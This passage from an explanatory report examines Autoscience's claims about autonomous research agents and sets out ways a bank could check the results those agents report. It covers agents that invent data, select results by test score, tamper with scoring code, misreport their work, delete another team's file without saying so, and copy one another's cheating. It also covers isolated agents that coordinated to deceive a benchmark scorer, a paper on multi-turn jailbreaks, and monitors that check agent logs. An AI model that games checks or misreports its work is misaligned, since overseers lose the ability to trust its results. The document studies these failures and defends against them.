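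Autoscience also said that readers should be able to tell AI-generated work from human work. The conference programme did not always make this possible. ICLR's list for the *Building Trust* workshop includes a paper by Zochi on getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation, but credits only two people, Andy Zhou and Ron Arel.

### Rules since then

ICLR has since introduced rules that required authors and reviewers for its 2026 conference to disclose their use of language models. Reviewers who didn't disclose their own use risked having their papers *desk rejected*, or rejected without review. ICLR also told reviewers to notify the area chair, who supervises the reviews, if they discovered undisclosed use in a paper.

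Under these rules, Autoscience could not submit a paper by Carl to the main conference without saying that it had used AI. But the rules don't fully settle the dispute. Reviewers would see from the disclosure in each paper whether it involved AI, so a blind test like Sakana's would need a special arrangement. And an author who asked a chatbot to tidy up some sentences would have to report using a language model, just as a company whose agent did the whole project would.

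Disclosure is also hard to enforce. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analyzed 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). It classified 21% of the reviews, about 16,000, as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Only 9% of the papers had more than 50% AI content. Detection software makes mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a similar test classified nearly all reviews from 2022 as human-written.

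This makes it harder to interpret future claims that an AI system has passed peer review. Automated reviewers gave Agent Laboratory's papers much higher scores than people did. If language models write some of the reviews of an agent's paper, it may be accepted partly because they give higher scores. To make its result convincing, a company would now have to show that people wrote the reviews.

Some researchers would prefer separate venues. A suggestion published alongside *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) calls for venues that encourage AI-assisted safety research, so that people doing this work don't have to burden the mainstream ones. In 2025, Autoscience planned to propose a workshop for autonomous research systems at NeurIPS. Aaron Schein, one of the organisers of the workshop that took part in Sakana's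 experiment, told Scientific American that nobody will be able to take away the power to generate such papers.

A separate venue, Agents4Science, already exists. Its *Paper Submissions* describes a system in which three AI reviewers score each paper from 1 to 6. Each paper also receives separate grades for AI's share of the work in developing the hypothesis, designing the experiment, analysing the data and writing. The grades run from A, meaning people did more than 95% of the work, to D, meaning AI did more than 95%. Automated audits also check the submitted code.

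Grades like these would have made the argument between Autoscience and Sakana much clearer, because Carl's first paper would presumably have scored lower than Sakana's for writing. But they wouldn't have shown who made two important decisions about Carl's work: which projects to stop and which papers to submit. Those decisions fall outside the four stages, so an agent could get a D for every stage while people made both.

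## What does the Kaggle silver medal show?

Autoscience's second public result is a silver medal in Santa 2025, a contest on Kaggle. Announcing the medal in March 2026, Autoscience said that 3,300 teams had competed and that no fully autonomous system had previously placed in a live, featured Kaggle competition. *Featured* competitions are Kaggle's main contests and usually offer medals and prize money, while its Playground competitions are for practice and offer neither.

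### The contest

Competitors had to pack identical, flat Christmas tree shapes into the smallest possible square without overlap. There were 200 puzzles, one for each number of trees from 1 to 200. Teams submitted a horizontal position, a vertical position and an angle for each tree, according to the contest description, *Santa 2025*. The four best teams shared $40,000, and another $10,000 went to the team that held first place for the longest unbroken period.

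Kaggle calculated the score directly from these positions. If *s*ₙ is the side of the smallest square that contains the *n* trees, then

score = *s*₁² ÷ 1 + *s*₂² ÷ 2 + … + *s*₂₀₀² ÷ 200

A lower score is better. Each term is the area used per tree, so the 200-tree puzzle counts for about as much as the ten-tree puzzle. Shrinking the side of every box by 1% would lower the score by about 2%. clist.by's *Santa 2025*, a page of early standings, lists the fifth-place team with a score of 83.49, or about 0.42 per tree, 73 days before the competition's end on 30 January 2026.

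A simple program for this task starts with any arrangement that has no overlaps. It moves or turns one tree slightly and keeps the change if there are still no overlaps and the box can shrink. Eventually no small change helps, so better programs sometimes accept a worse arrangement for a while or start again from a different pattern.

Researchers have long studied such problems, and competitors could adapt their methods. For example, *Square Tree, or How To Pack 200 X-mas Trees*, by akaliutau, describes a solver inspired by the contest. It modifies Sparrow, a published method that packs shapes into a long strip, starting from random positions. The new solver packs trees into square boxes and starts from a lattice, a regular repeating pattern of trees, so it skips the slow early stage of the search. An agent that reads papers could plausibly have done something similar, but Autoscience has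 not described its system's method.

### How good is a silver medal?

Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on the number of teams. OpenAI adopted the same rules for MLE-bench, its benchmark of past Kaggle contests.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
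| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

With 3,300 teams, gold medals go to about the first 16 and silver medals to the rest of the first 165. Autoscience has announced neither its rank nor its score, so it may have finished anywhere from about 17th, just short of gold, to about 165th. A team in 165th place may have done little more than refine an arrangement that somebody else had published. Only prize winners had to provide a detailed write-up of their solution, which may be why Autoscience's method remains unknown.

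### How much could competitors borrow?

Kaggle users often publish their code and discuss methods while a contest is still running. *CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected 15,733 notebooks (documents containing code that others can run) and 12,951 discussions posted before the deadlines of 75 past contests. That is about 210 notebooks and 170 discussions per contest.

Shared work probably helped competitors more in Santa 2025 than in most contests. A submission was a list of positions, so anyone who had another team's file could submit it unchanged or use it as a starting point. Because the 200 puzzles were independent, a competitor could also combine several published files by taking the best arrangement for each number of trees. The combined file would score at least as well as any of the originals.

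In the early standings, the entrants in 142nd and 144th place both scored 88.33. The score is the sum of 200 areas, and two programs written separately would be unlikely to produce sums that match to two decimal places, so both entrants had probably run the same public notebook.

Building on public work is normal on Kaggle, and Mira is meant to do much the same with published papers. But the medal is more impressive if Autoscience's system started from nothing than if it started from the best public arrangements, in which case it only had to improve them by more than most other teams did. Autoscience has not disclosed where the system started.

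Access to public code doesn't guarantee a good result. Li and colleagues built an agent, also called CoMind, that studies notebooks and discussions, then gives several coding agents ideas based on them. On 20 past contests with a five-hour limit, it beat 66.8% of the human competitors on average. AIDE, the older agent that always builds on its best version, beat 51.2% without public code and only 46.9% with popular notebooks.

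### What the task leaves out

Packing trees differs from improving the bank's fraud model in several ways, most of which make packing easier for an agent. Luck doesn't affect the score, so the best-scoring of a hundred arrangements really is the best of them, and an agent can search for weeks without overfitting.

The contest also involved no training data. A system could win a medal without training a model, and model training is the main thing Autoscience sells. It didn't have to work out what a badly labelled column meant, predict whether a gain would last, or return an answer quickly enough for a waiting shopper.

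The medal suggests that the system can write fast, correct code for an unfamiliar problem and keep improving a result long after the easy gains have been made. A bank would value both abilities. The contest is closer to some work in manufacturing, one of the fields Autoscience is targeting, because cutting parts from a metal sheet with little waste is also a packing problem.

### Was Autoscience's system the first?

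Several AI systems had done well in data competitions before January 2026, but Autoscience's claim covers only fully autonomous systems in live, featured contests.

Agent K, from Huawei and University College London, had the longest list of medals. In *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*, Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024) tested it on 81 Kaggle contests, and its scores were equivalent to 9 gold, 8 silver and 12 bronze medals. Four of the golds and four of the silvers were in contests that actually awarded medals. One of those golds was in "Give Me Some Credit", which involved predicting which borrowers would get into financial difficulty, a task much closer to fraud detection than packing trees is.

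However, Agent K submitted its solutions to Kaggle after the contests had ended, and the researchers assigned these medals based on where it would have placed. It could therefore use methods that were not available to the human teams. When the researchers excluded solutions that relied on models released after a contest's deadline, 19 of the 29 medals remained. The training data for Agent K's language model might also have included winning solutions. Grosnit and colleagues consider this risk small, and point out that the agent beat more than 88% of participants in two contests that ended after the training data's cutoff date. But both were Playground contests, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested no recent featured ones.

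CoMind is a more serious rival because Li and colleagues entered it in eight contests that were still running, with 24 hours for each. The last column of the table applies Kaggle's medal thresholds to CoMind's position, although some of the contests awarded no medals.

| Contest | CoMind's rank | Teams | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | Gold |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Gold |
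| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Silver |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Bronze |

CoMind reached medal level in all eight contests and beat 92.6% of competitors on average. At least one of the eight, the RSNA contest to find aneurysms in brain scans, was a featured contest. CoMind relied on public work throughout, and in three of the contests it failed to improve on the best public notebook.

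These were rankings in contests that were still running, though, and Li and colleagues report no final medals. Only 51 teams had entered MABe Behavior when CoMind was third, so that contest had probably just begun. Strong teams often submit their best work in the last few days, so CoMind would have had to keep improving to hold its place. CoMind's results contradict Autoscience's claim only if "placed" means reaching a medal position in a live featured contest, which CoMind did months earlier, rather than winning a medal at the end.

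An earlier result came from outside Kaggle, in a contest much more like packing trees. AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, holds a world final in heuristics, where finding a perfect answer is impractical and competitors try to get the best score they can. In 2025 an OpenAI model competed on its own under the same conditions as the human finalists and came second after leading until about halfway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Second place among finalists is a better result than silver in an open contest, but the final lasted only ten hours, while Santa 2025 lasted more than ten weeks.

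Autonomy is the hardest part of the claim to check, because Kaggle's ranking confirms a team's score but not who did the work. Over ten weeks, a member of staff could have restarted a stalled search, stopped a poor one, or suggested starting from a lattice, and any of these might have raised the team's rank by many places. Staff gave Carl signals to stop or continue during its research, and Autoscience has not said whether anyone did so in this competition. A log of the system's actions and every human message would largely settle whether it worked autonomously.

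Autoscience may therefore be right that it was first, but only on a fairly narrow definition.

### Ordinary agents on ordinary data

DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, tested how far someone with no knowledge of data science could get with widely available agents. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes trials of Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, using GPT 5.2 Codex. Each agent had 24 hours, a mid-level consumer GPU, and the same documents, data and example solution as the human entrants. When an agent stopped, staff prompted it to keep going, mostly by typing "Continue", but gave it no expert advice.

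The trials used three past competitions. Two were practice contests. Conser-vision involved identifying animals in wildlife camera photographs, and Flu Shot Learning involved predicting who had been vaccinated from a table of data. The third, Goodnight Moon, was a recent prize contest on scoring recordings of young children's reading exercises.

The table gives each agent a final rank, for the version it chose to submit, and a best rank, for the version that did best on the real test. "Progress" is 0% at the score of DrivenData's example solution and 100% at the winner's score.

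| Contest | Agent | Final rank | Best rank | Final progress | Best progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conser-vision (573 entrants) | Claude Code | 51 | 20 | 45% | 60% |
| | Codex | 20 | 11 | 62% | 75% |
| Flu Shot Learning (2,277) | Claude Code | 251 | 251 | 93% | 93% |
| | Codex | 297 | 297 | 92% | 92% |
| Goodnight Moon (37) | Claude Code | 33 | 19 | −25% | 42% |
| | Codex | 19 | 12 | 46% | 52% |

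Under Kaggle's rules, Codex's 20th place in Conser-vision would earn silver. Both agents would narrowly miss bronze in Flu Shot Learning, and neither would come close to a medal in Goodnight Moon, the only one of the three contests that offered a prize.

Choosing the wrong version hurt the results. In Goodnight Moon, Claude Code built a model that made 42% of the possible progress, then submitted one that was worse than the example it had started with. In Conser-vision, it planned to check its models on five splits of the data but used only one. As on MLE-bench, some of the gap between final and best ranks is due to luck. But an agent that packs trees can't choose the wrong version, because it can measure every box. This is the main reason a medal in Santa 2025 is weak evidence of how well an agent handles noisy data.

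Flu Shot Learning also shows that a rank can reveal little about a model's value. Claude Code finished behind 250 entrants but made 93% of the possible progress, because the top scores were very close. A bank might be satisfied with the 251st-best fraud model if it caught almost as much fraud as the best one.

Clark found that without a target score in their instructions, the agents tried a couple of models and stopped. An impossible target worked as well as a realistic one. The agents also avoided training runs longer than about 15 minutes, although winning models sometimes need days of training. When staff got Codex to work on Goodnight Moon for nine days instead of one, its best rank rose from 12th to 7th and its progress from 52% to 66%. If Autoscience's system worked on Santa 2025 for weeks without prompting, it had overcome a weakness that these agents still had.

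The same agent could also place in the top 2% in one session and only in the top 50% in another, so one good result, including Autoscience's, is a poor guide to what a customer would get on a typical project. Autoscience hasn't disclosed how many other contests its system entered.

### Stronger results in 2026

A person working with agents has done better than silver on a problem close to the bank's. In March 2026, a Kaggle Playground contest asked competitors to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes the winning entry, for which an NVIDIA employee guided three language models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments.

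The contest scored entries by *AUC*, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen customer who left as more likely to leave than a randomly chosen customer who stayed. The language models first explored the data and built simple models of several kinds. They then created new columns and tuned the models, using ideas from papers, public code, the employee and their own analysis. Predictions were saved from every experiment, good or bad.

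The final solution combined 150 of the 850 models by *stacking*, which means training a new model on the predictions of earlier ones. Each earlier prediction has to come from a model that didn't train on that customer's data. Otherwise the new model would give too much weight to the models that had memorised the most training data. The winner stacked models in four levels.

A bank would struggle to run 150 models while a shopper waits to pay. It could train one smaller model to imitate their combined predictions, a technique the NVIDIA employee recommends, but the smaller model would probably be less accurate. The employee also chose the overall plan, which followed methods already proven by Kaggle's top competitors, so the win is stronger evidence that agents can be fast assistants than that they can do research independently.

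Human direction was also important to winning a silver medal later in the year. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes a three-month contest on predicting the geology around wells. Agents wrote essentially all of his code, while he decided what to try. His team came 93rd out of more than 6,000. Autoscience also won a silver medal, so a customer can't tell from the medals whether an autonomous system or a skilled person with agents would do better.

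The best autonomous results of 2026 came from contests outside Kaggle. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model won AtCoder's finals that year with 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Those problems, like tree packing, didn't involve training a model. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, entrants tried to train the best possible language model within a strict size limit. Aiden, an agent from Weco, worked on it for 22 days and set 7 of the 47 official records, more than any human entrant, according to PulseAugur's *AI agent tops OpenAI hiring competition with autonomous research*. Aiden and its human competitors built on each other's ideas. For a company that wants better models, Aiden's result is more relevant than Autoscience's medal, because each record was an improvement to a trained model that other people could inspect and use.

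## How can a reported result be checked?

An agent can report that a fraud model has improved when it hasn't, even if the agent's code ran without an error. Some false gains come from luck in choosing among many models, and the bank can estimate how much luck contributed. But no statistical correction helps if the score measures the wrong thing.

Suppose an agent reports that its model catches 74% of September's fraud, compared with 70% for the baseline. Any of the following could make the claim false:

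- The agent couldn't load September's payments, so its code generated artificial ones and scored the model on those.
- It scored the model only on weeks when fraud was easy to spot.
- It trained the model 50 times and reported the best run.
- The model used information that it won't have when a shopper pays, such as a column recording that the bank later cancelled the card. This is a form of *leakage*, in which answers from the test get into the training data or the model's inputs.
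- The report credits a new way to represent purchases, but the code doesn't contain it and the gain came from something else.

Programmers often use made-up data to check that a program runs, so it is natural for an agent to do the same. The result is false if the agent leaves that data in and reports the score as real. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents for earth science that failed to download a file and put random numbers in variables named as if they held model output. The developers' software now stops any program that does this, and a tool that can't reach its data must report a failure.

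Such cases are fairly common. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) found fabrication or misrepresentation in 34.2% of 231 runs. The benchmark was designed to pressure agents to complete their tasks, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which about 80% of the cases examined had fabricated or invalid results.

### Scores that should have been impossible

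In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of Carnegie Mellon University designed experiments to expose such faults. They tested Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 on a puzzle they had invented, so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. The systems had to train a model to predict whether a row of coloured shapes should be labelled "accept" or "reject" under a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

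The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test data, and in half of the runs they did the same to the training data. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would get every reversed label wrong, so it could score only about 80% or 70% on the test. A much higher score would mean something had gone wrong.

In four of its 20 runs, AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97.5% and 100%. It had sometimes used only part of the dataset or generated a new one, and it didn't always mention this in its papers. An artificial dataset would probably contain no reversed labels, so a perfect score would be possible. Neither system looked at the test data, although the researchers had expected to catch systems doing so.

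Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling only once, when it scored 71% after using a subset of the data, and that could be luck. In another run it created its own dataset to save time but scored 66%, so comparing the score with the ceiling did not reveal the substitution. This check catches substituted data only when the substitute is much easier than the original.

The researchers also tested how each system chose which experiment to report. They gave it five candidates, ranked from best to worst by training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the order of only the test scores. A careful researcher would still pick the same candidate.

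| | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best candidate by training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Picked the worst | 0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Both systems therefore used the test set to select their results. This is easy to prevent by withholding the test scores from the agent.

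The choice of data was less consistent. When the researchers offered 20 datasets and listed the best known score for each, 47.1% of AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, the share was 18.0%. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets listed, whatever they were. Neither pattern would matter much to the bank if it chose the data and the measure itself.

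### What auditors need to see

Reviewers usually see only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested whether that is enough to detect four faults: a poor choice of dataset, leakage, misuse of a measure, and selection by test score. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They planted some faults by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them. A language model then judged each project.

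It was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. The improvement was largest for leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows which data the model trained on.

Even the better-informed auditor flagged 30% of sound projects. If 10 of the bank's 100 agents submitted faulty results, the auditor would catch about eight of them and flag 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. A current model would probably do better, but the bank would still need someone to investigate the warnings.

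### The ScientistOne audit

In *ScientistOne* (2026), Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues audited 75 papers by five automated research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as how to spread language models across GPUs. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The audit had four checks. The researchers reran each paper's code with the official scoring program and compared the result with the reported score, allowing for normal variation. Language models checked the code for violations of the task's rules. The researchers looked up every reference in scholarly databases. Finally, language models compared the code with the method described in the paper. People confirmed every fault that the first three checks found and a sample of the judgments from the last.

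| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

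The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware.

DeepScientist wrote its references from the language model's memory, and 21% of them were invented. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 took theirs from a database and invented none. All three of AutoResearchClaw's false references came from the same entry in a file included with the software, which listed a real paper under the wrong title.

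A score can go unconfirmed even if the system didn't misreport its work. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs, for example, crashed when rerun because a helper file was missing. AI Scientist-v2's failures are more worrying for a customer because, in four of seven cases, the paper took its score from a different version of the code than the one submitted. One paper reported 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. If this happened at the bank, the report would describe a different fraud model from the one the bank received.

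One DeepScientist paper treated higher numbers as better on a measure where lower was better, so its worst result looked like the best. AI-Researcher broke the rules on a task that involved rearranging a table so that a language model could process it faster. Its code moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but ruined the table. DeepScientist did the same once, but the audit didn't count it because only two of the five language model judges noticed.

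Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that won their comparison. They designed it to trace every claim to its evidence, and it checks its drafts in much the same ways as the audit does, which partly explains its good results. They also adapted the competing systems to the tasks. AI Scientist-v2 was made for training neural networks and needed extensive changes, and the researchers advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or on how well the method matches the code. The failures are still informative, because checking scores and references requires little judgment.

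ScientistOne also failed once, when one of its papers described a solver guided by a language model but the submitted code was an ordinary routing program that never called one. Accurate reporting didn't make the research sound. An automated reviewer accepted only 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, and one of the reviewer's most common complaints across all five systems was the lack of comparisons with published methods. A supplier could likewise report every number correctly but compare its fraud model with a weak baseline.

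Human research isn't a perfect standard either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models, in which none of the studies with runnable code were fully reproduced.

### How often do current agents cheat?

The systems in these audits used models that newer ones have surpassed. More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tests measures *reward hacking*, which means cheating to get a high score or to appear to finish a task. The result is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

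According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

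| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order of the best models is uncertain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers. Still, the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be noise, and a customer should ask Autoscience which language models drive its agents.

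Even a low rate of cheating matters when a hundred agents work on one problem. If each run has a 0.8% chance of cheating, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a hundred cheats is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. If each run's chance is 4.1%, the figure is over 98%. The bank then takes the model with the highest score, and a run that cheats by tampering with the scoring could easily win because it can report almost any score.

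These calculations probably overstate the danger for a careful bank. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which the bank can partly remove, and deleting another team's file wouldn't raise a fraud score. But the calculations also assume that agents don't copy one another's cheating, and the danger could be greater if they do.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too. When they saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

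If its agents share findings, Autoscience should delete any cheat from the shared record instead of just marking it as rejected. Isolating the agents would also help, if the isolation holds. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

### Which checks would work for a hundred agents?

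The only checks Autoscience has described are those for Carl's papers, which included code review, reruns, novelty checks and verification by outside researchers. These checks were thorough for four papers, but a hundred agents would produce far more work to check.

Reviewing all the code would take too long. The best solutions by Google's MARS agent had about 1,100 lines each, so a hundred agents would produce about 110,000 lines. An engineer who reviews 300 lines an hour would need nine weeks. Reviewing only the winner would take less than four hours, so it makes sense to review code only once the bank has a few finalists.

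Rerunning code requires computers rather than people, so it scales well. It would catch a paper that reports the wrong version's score, but code with leakage will produce the same false score every time. AI News reported that the reruns ensured Carl's findings weren't coincidental. That is true only if the reruns used new data or different random starting numbers, because an identical calculation would give the same result even if the original finding was a coincidence.

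The bank can skip the novelty checks. Outside researchers couldn't easily work with its card data, and holding a hackathon for every result would be impractical. They would do better to attack the scoring system once, before any agents start, because a secure scorer protects every run.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how much a secure scorer helps. Agents had to improve models on three tasks, including predicting credit risk from a table. When they could edit the scoring code, they did so in half of the runs, although nobody had told them to. When the researchers computed the score with a separate copy of the code that the agents couldn't reach, tampering never worked. Using the separate copy made the median run 25% to 31% longer.

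The rate of one half may not apply to current agents. It comes from two small open models, and the runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may account for all of the tampering. But the defence doesn't depend on the rate. Without protection, the researchers' own attacks succeeded every time. Locking the scorer stopped only tampering, blocking access to the test data stopped only leakage, and doing both stopped all of the attacks.

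Language models can check logs that people don't have time to read. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to check every step of an agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. The institute tested this monitor on examples that people had found, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks.

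Auditing agents can miss less obvious errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a report that gave the rate of confusion between two rare classes as 34% when it was 43%. Only five of nine auditing agents noticed, because the correct number was buried in a program's output. If the bank uses several auditors on a few finalists, it should investigate a warning from any one auditor. That would produce too many false warnings for a hundred models, but a manageable number for three.

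### A procedure for the bank

The bank can run the cheap checks on every agent and the expensive ones only on the finalists. If a fraud model takes an hour to train, the checks add about a dozen hours of computing. At $22 an hour, that costs less than $300, compared with $52,800 for running a hundred agents for a day. The checks cost more in the bank's own engineers' time than in computing.

1. **Set the rules first.** The bank writes down the measure, the baseline, the months of data and the smallest gain worth having. One percentage point is a reasonable minimum if October has 2,000 frauds and two models disagree on 100 of them. A new model that is no better than the baseline would then gain a point or more by luck only about 3% of the time.

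2. **Lock the scorer and the test set.** Agents send in predictions for September and receive only a score. Neither they nor the supplier can reach the scoring code or October's payments. The bank stores each October payment as it looked when the shopper paid. Otherwise the column about cancelled cards would raise the test score too.

3. **Run a trial with no right answer.** The bank gives a few agents a practice dataset in which it has randomly shuffled the fraud labels, and lets them calculate their own scores. If the model may flag 1% of payments, it should catch about 1% of these "frauds". The correct report is that nothing worked. An agent that reports 20% has probably invented data or trained on the answers. This trial won't catch the column about cancelled cards, because shuffling breaks its link with fraud.

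4. **Keep every log.** The supplier hands over the code, data and score for all runs, including failures. The bank compares them with the computing bill. If a hundred agents used 2,400 hours and the logs cover 1,500, it asks what happened in the other 900.

5. **Rebuild the three best models.** The bank's engineers train each one three times from the submitted code, with different random starting numbers, on a clean machine without internet access. They drop any model whose reported score is well above all three results.

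6. **Read the code.** Several language models audit the finalists' code and logs. An engineer then reads every change from the baseline and asks when the bank learns the value in each column. If the answer is "after the customer complains", the model can't use that column.

7. **Test the explanation.** If the report credits a new way to represent purchases, the engineers remove it from each finalist and train again. Most of the gain should disappear.

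8. **Open October once.** The bank chooses one finalist, then scores it and the baseline on October's payments. If the gain is below the minimum from the first step, the bank keeps its baseline. The runner-up has to wait for November's payments.

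## Have such agents improved models that companies use?

Agents have improved models that serve users at YouTube and Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, and both companies tested the changes live. Autoscience may have done the same in finance, manufacturing or fraud detection, the fields it is targeting, but its announcement and the coverage by Semafor, Buntz and SiliconANGLE include no named customer, case study or measured result.

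Cowan estimates that slow adoption costs some companies a "six- or seven-figure" sum, but Autoscience hasn't achieved that saving for anyone. Buntz illustrates the value of fast adoption with the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI and others that quickly adopted it gained years on their rivals. But very few papers matter that much, and the transformer paper's importance was much harder to recognize in 2017 than it is now.

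Adaption, a startup whose AutoScientist agent adapts language models to particular tasks, reports win rates from 48% to 64% against settings chosen by its own staff. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. These are the company's own tests, so they don't establish that any customer's product improved.

### Live tests at YouTube

The best evidence is *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes two agents that work on YouTube's models for ranking videos. Every day, the first agent proposes changes to a model's code, trains the changed versions and scores them on past data. The second picks the most promising versions, tests them on a share of real users and ends the trials that go badly. Both agents read a journal of earlier versions and their scores. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results of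 the live trials.

YouTube needs the live trials because a model can get better at its training task without pleasing users more. This is clearest when an agent changes the *reward*, the rule that defines a good recommendation during training. Predicting only clicks is easier than predicting both clicks and satisfaction, so a model that does the first will make smaller errors than one that does the second, and their errors can't be compared. For such changes, the agent used a separate measure, such as how closely a model's predictions matched which videos people went on to watch for a long time.

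The bank would have the same problem if an agent redefined fraud to leave out the cases that are hardest to detect. The model's score would rise, but thieves would steal just as much.

The table shows changes in two business measures that Google doesn't name. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Change | All of YouTube | The part of YouTube concerned |
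|---|---|---|
| New training procedure | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Better settings for the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| New training procedure, second model | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
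| New network structure, second model | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

These gains are tiny, as are most of the gains that YouTube's engineers make. On the site-wide measure, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of the changes that engineers had launched by hand over six months, and on the local one they beat 73%. Engineers had also spent several months looking for reward settings that improved both measures without finding any, and the agent found some in two weeks.

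The comparison with engineers covers only changes that were good enough to launch. The agents ran roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for people, and presumably most of the agents' experiments produced nothing worth launching. Choosing the best results from many live trials also favours lucky ones, so the smallest gains in the table are probably a little overstated, though the 1.10% gain is far too large to be luck.

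### 374 ideas at Kuaishou

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that Kuaishou used for three weeks on its main video feed and its local services. Three copies of the system produced 374 ideas, of which 10 (2.7%) became changes ready to launch. The success rate in Karpathy's longer autoresearch run was similar, at 3%. Kuaishou tested the ideas in live trials and rejected any that harmed certain protected measures, even if they improved others.

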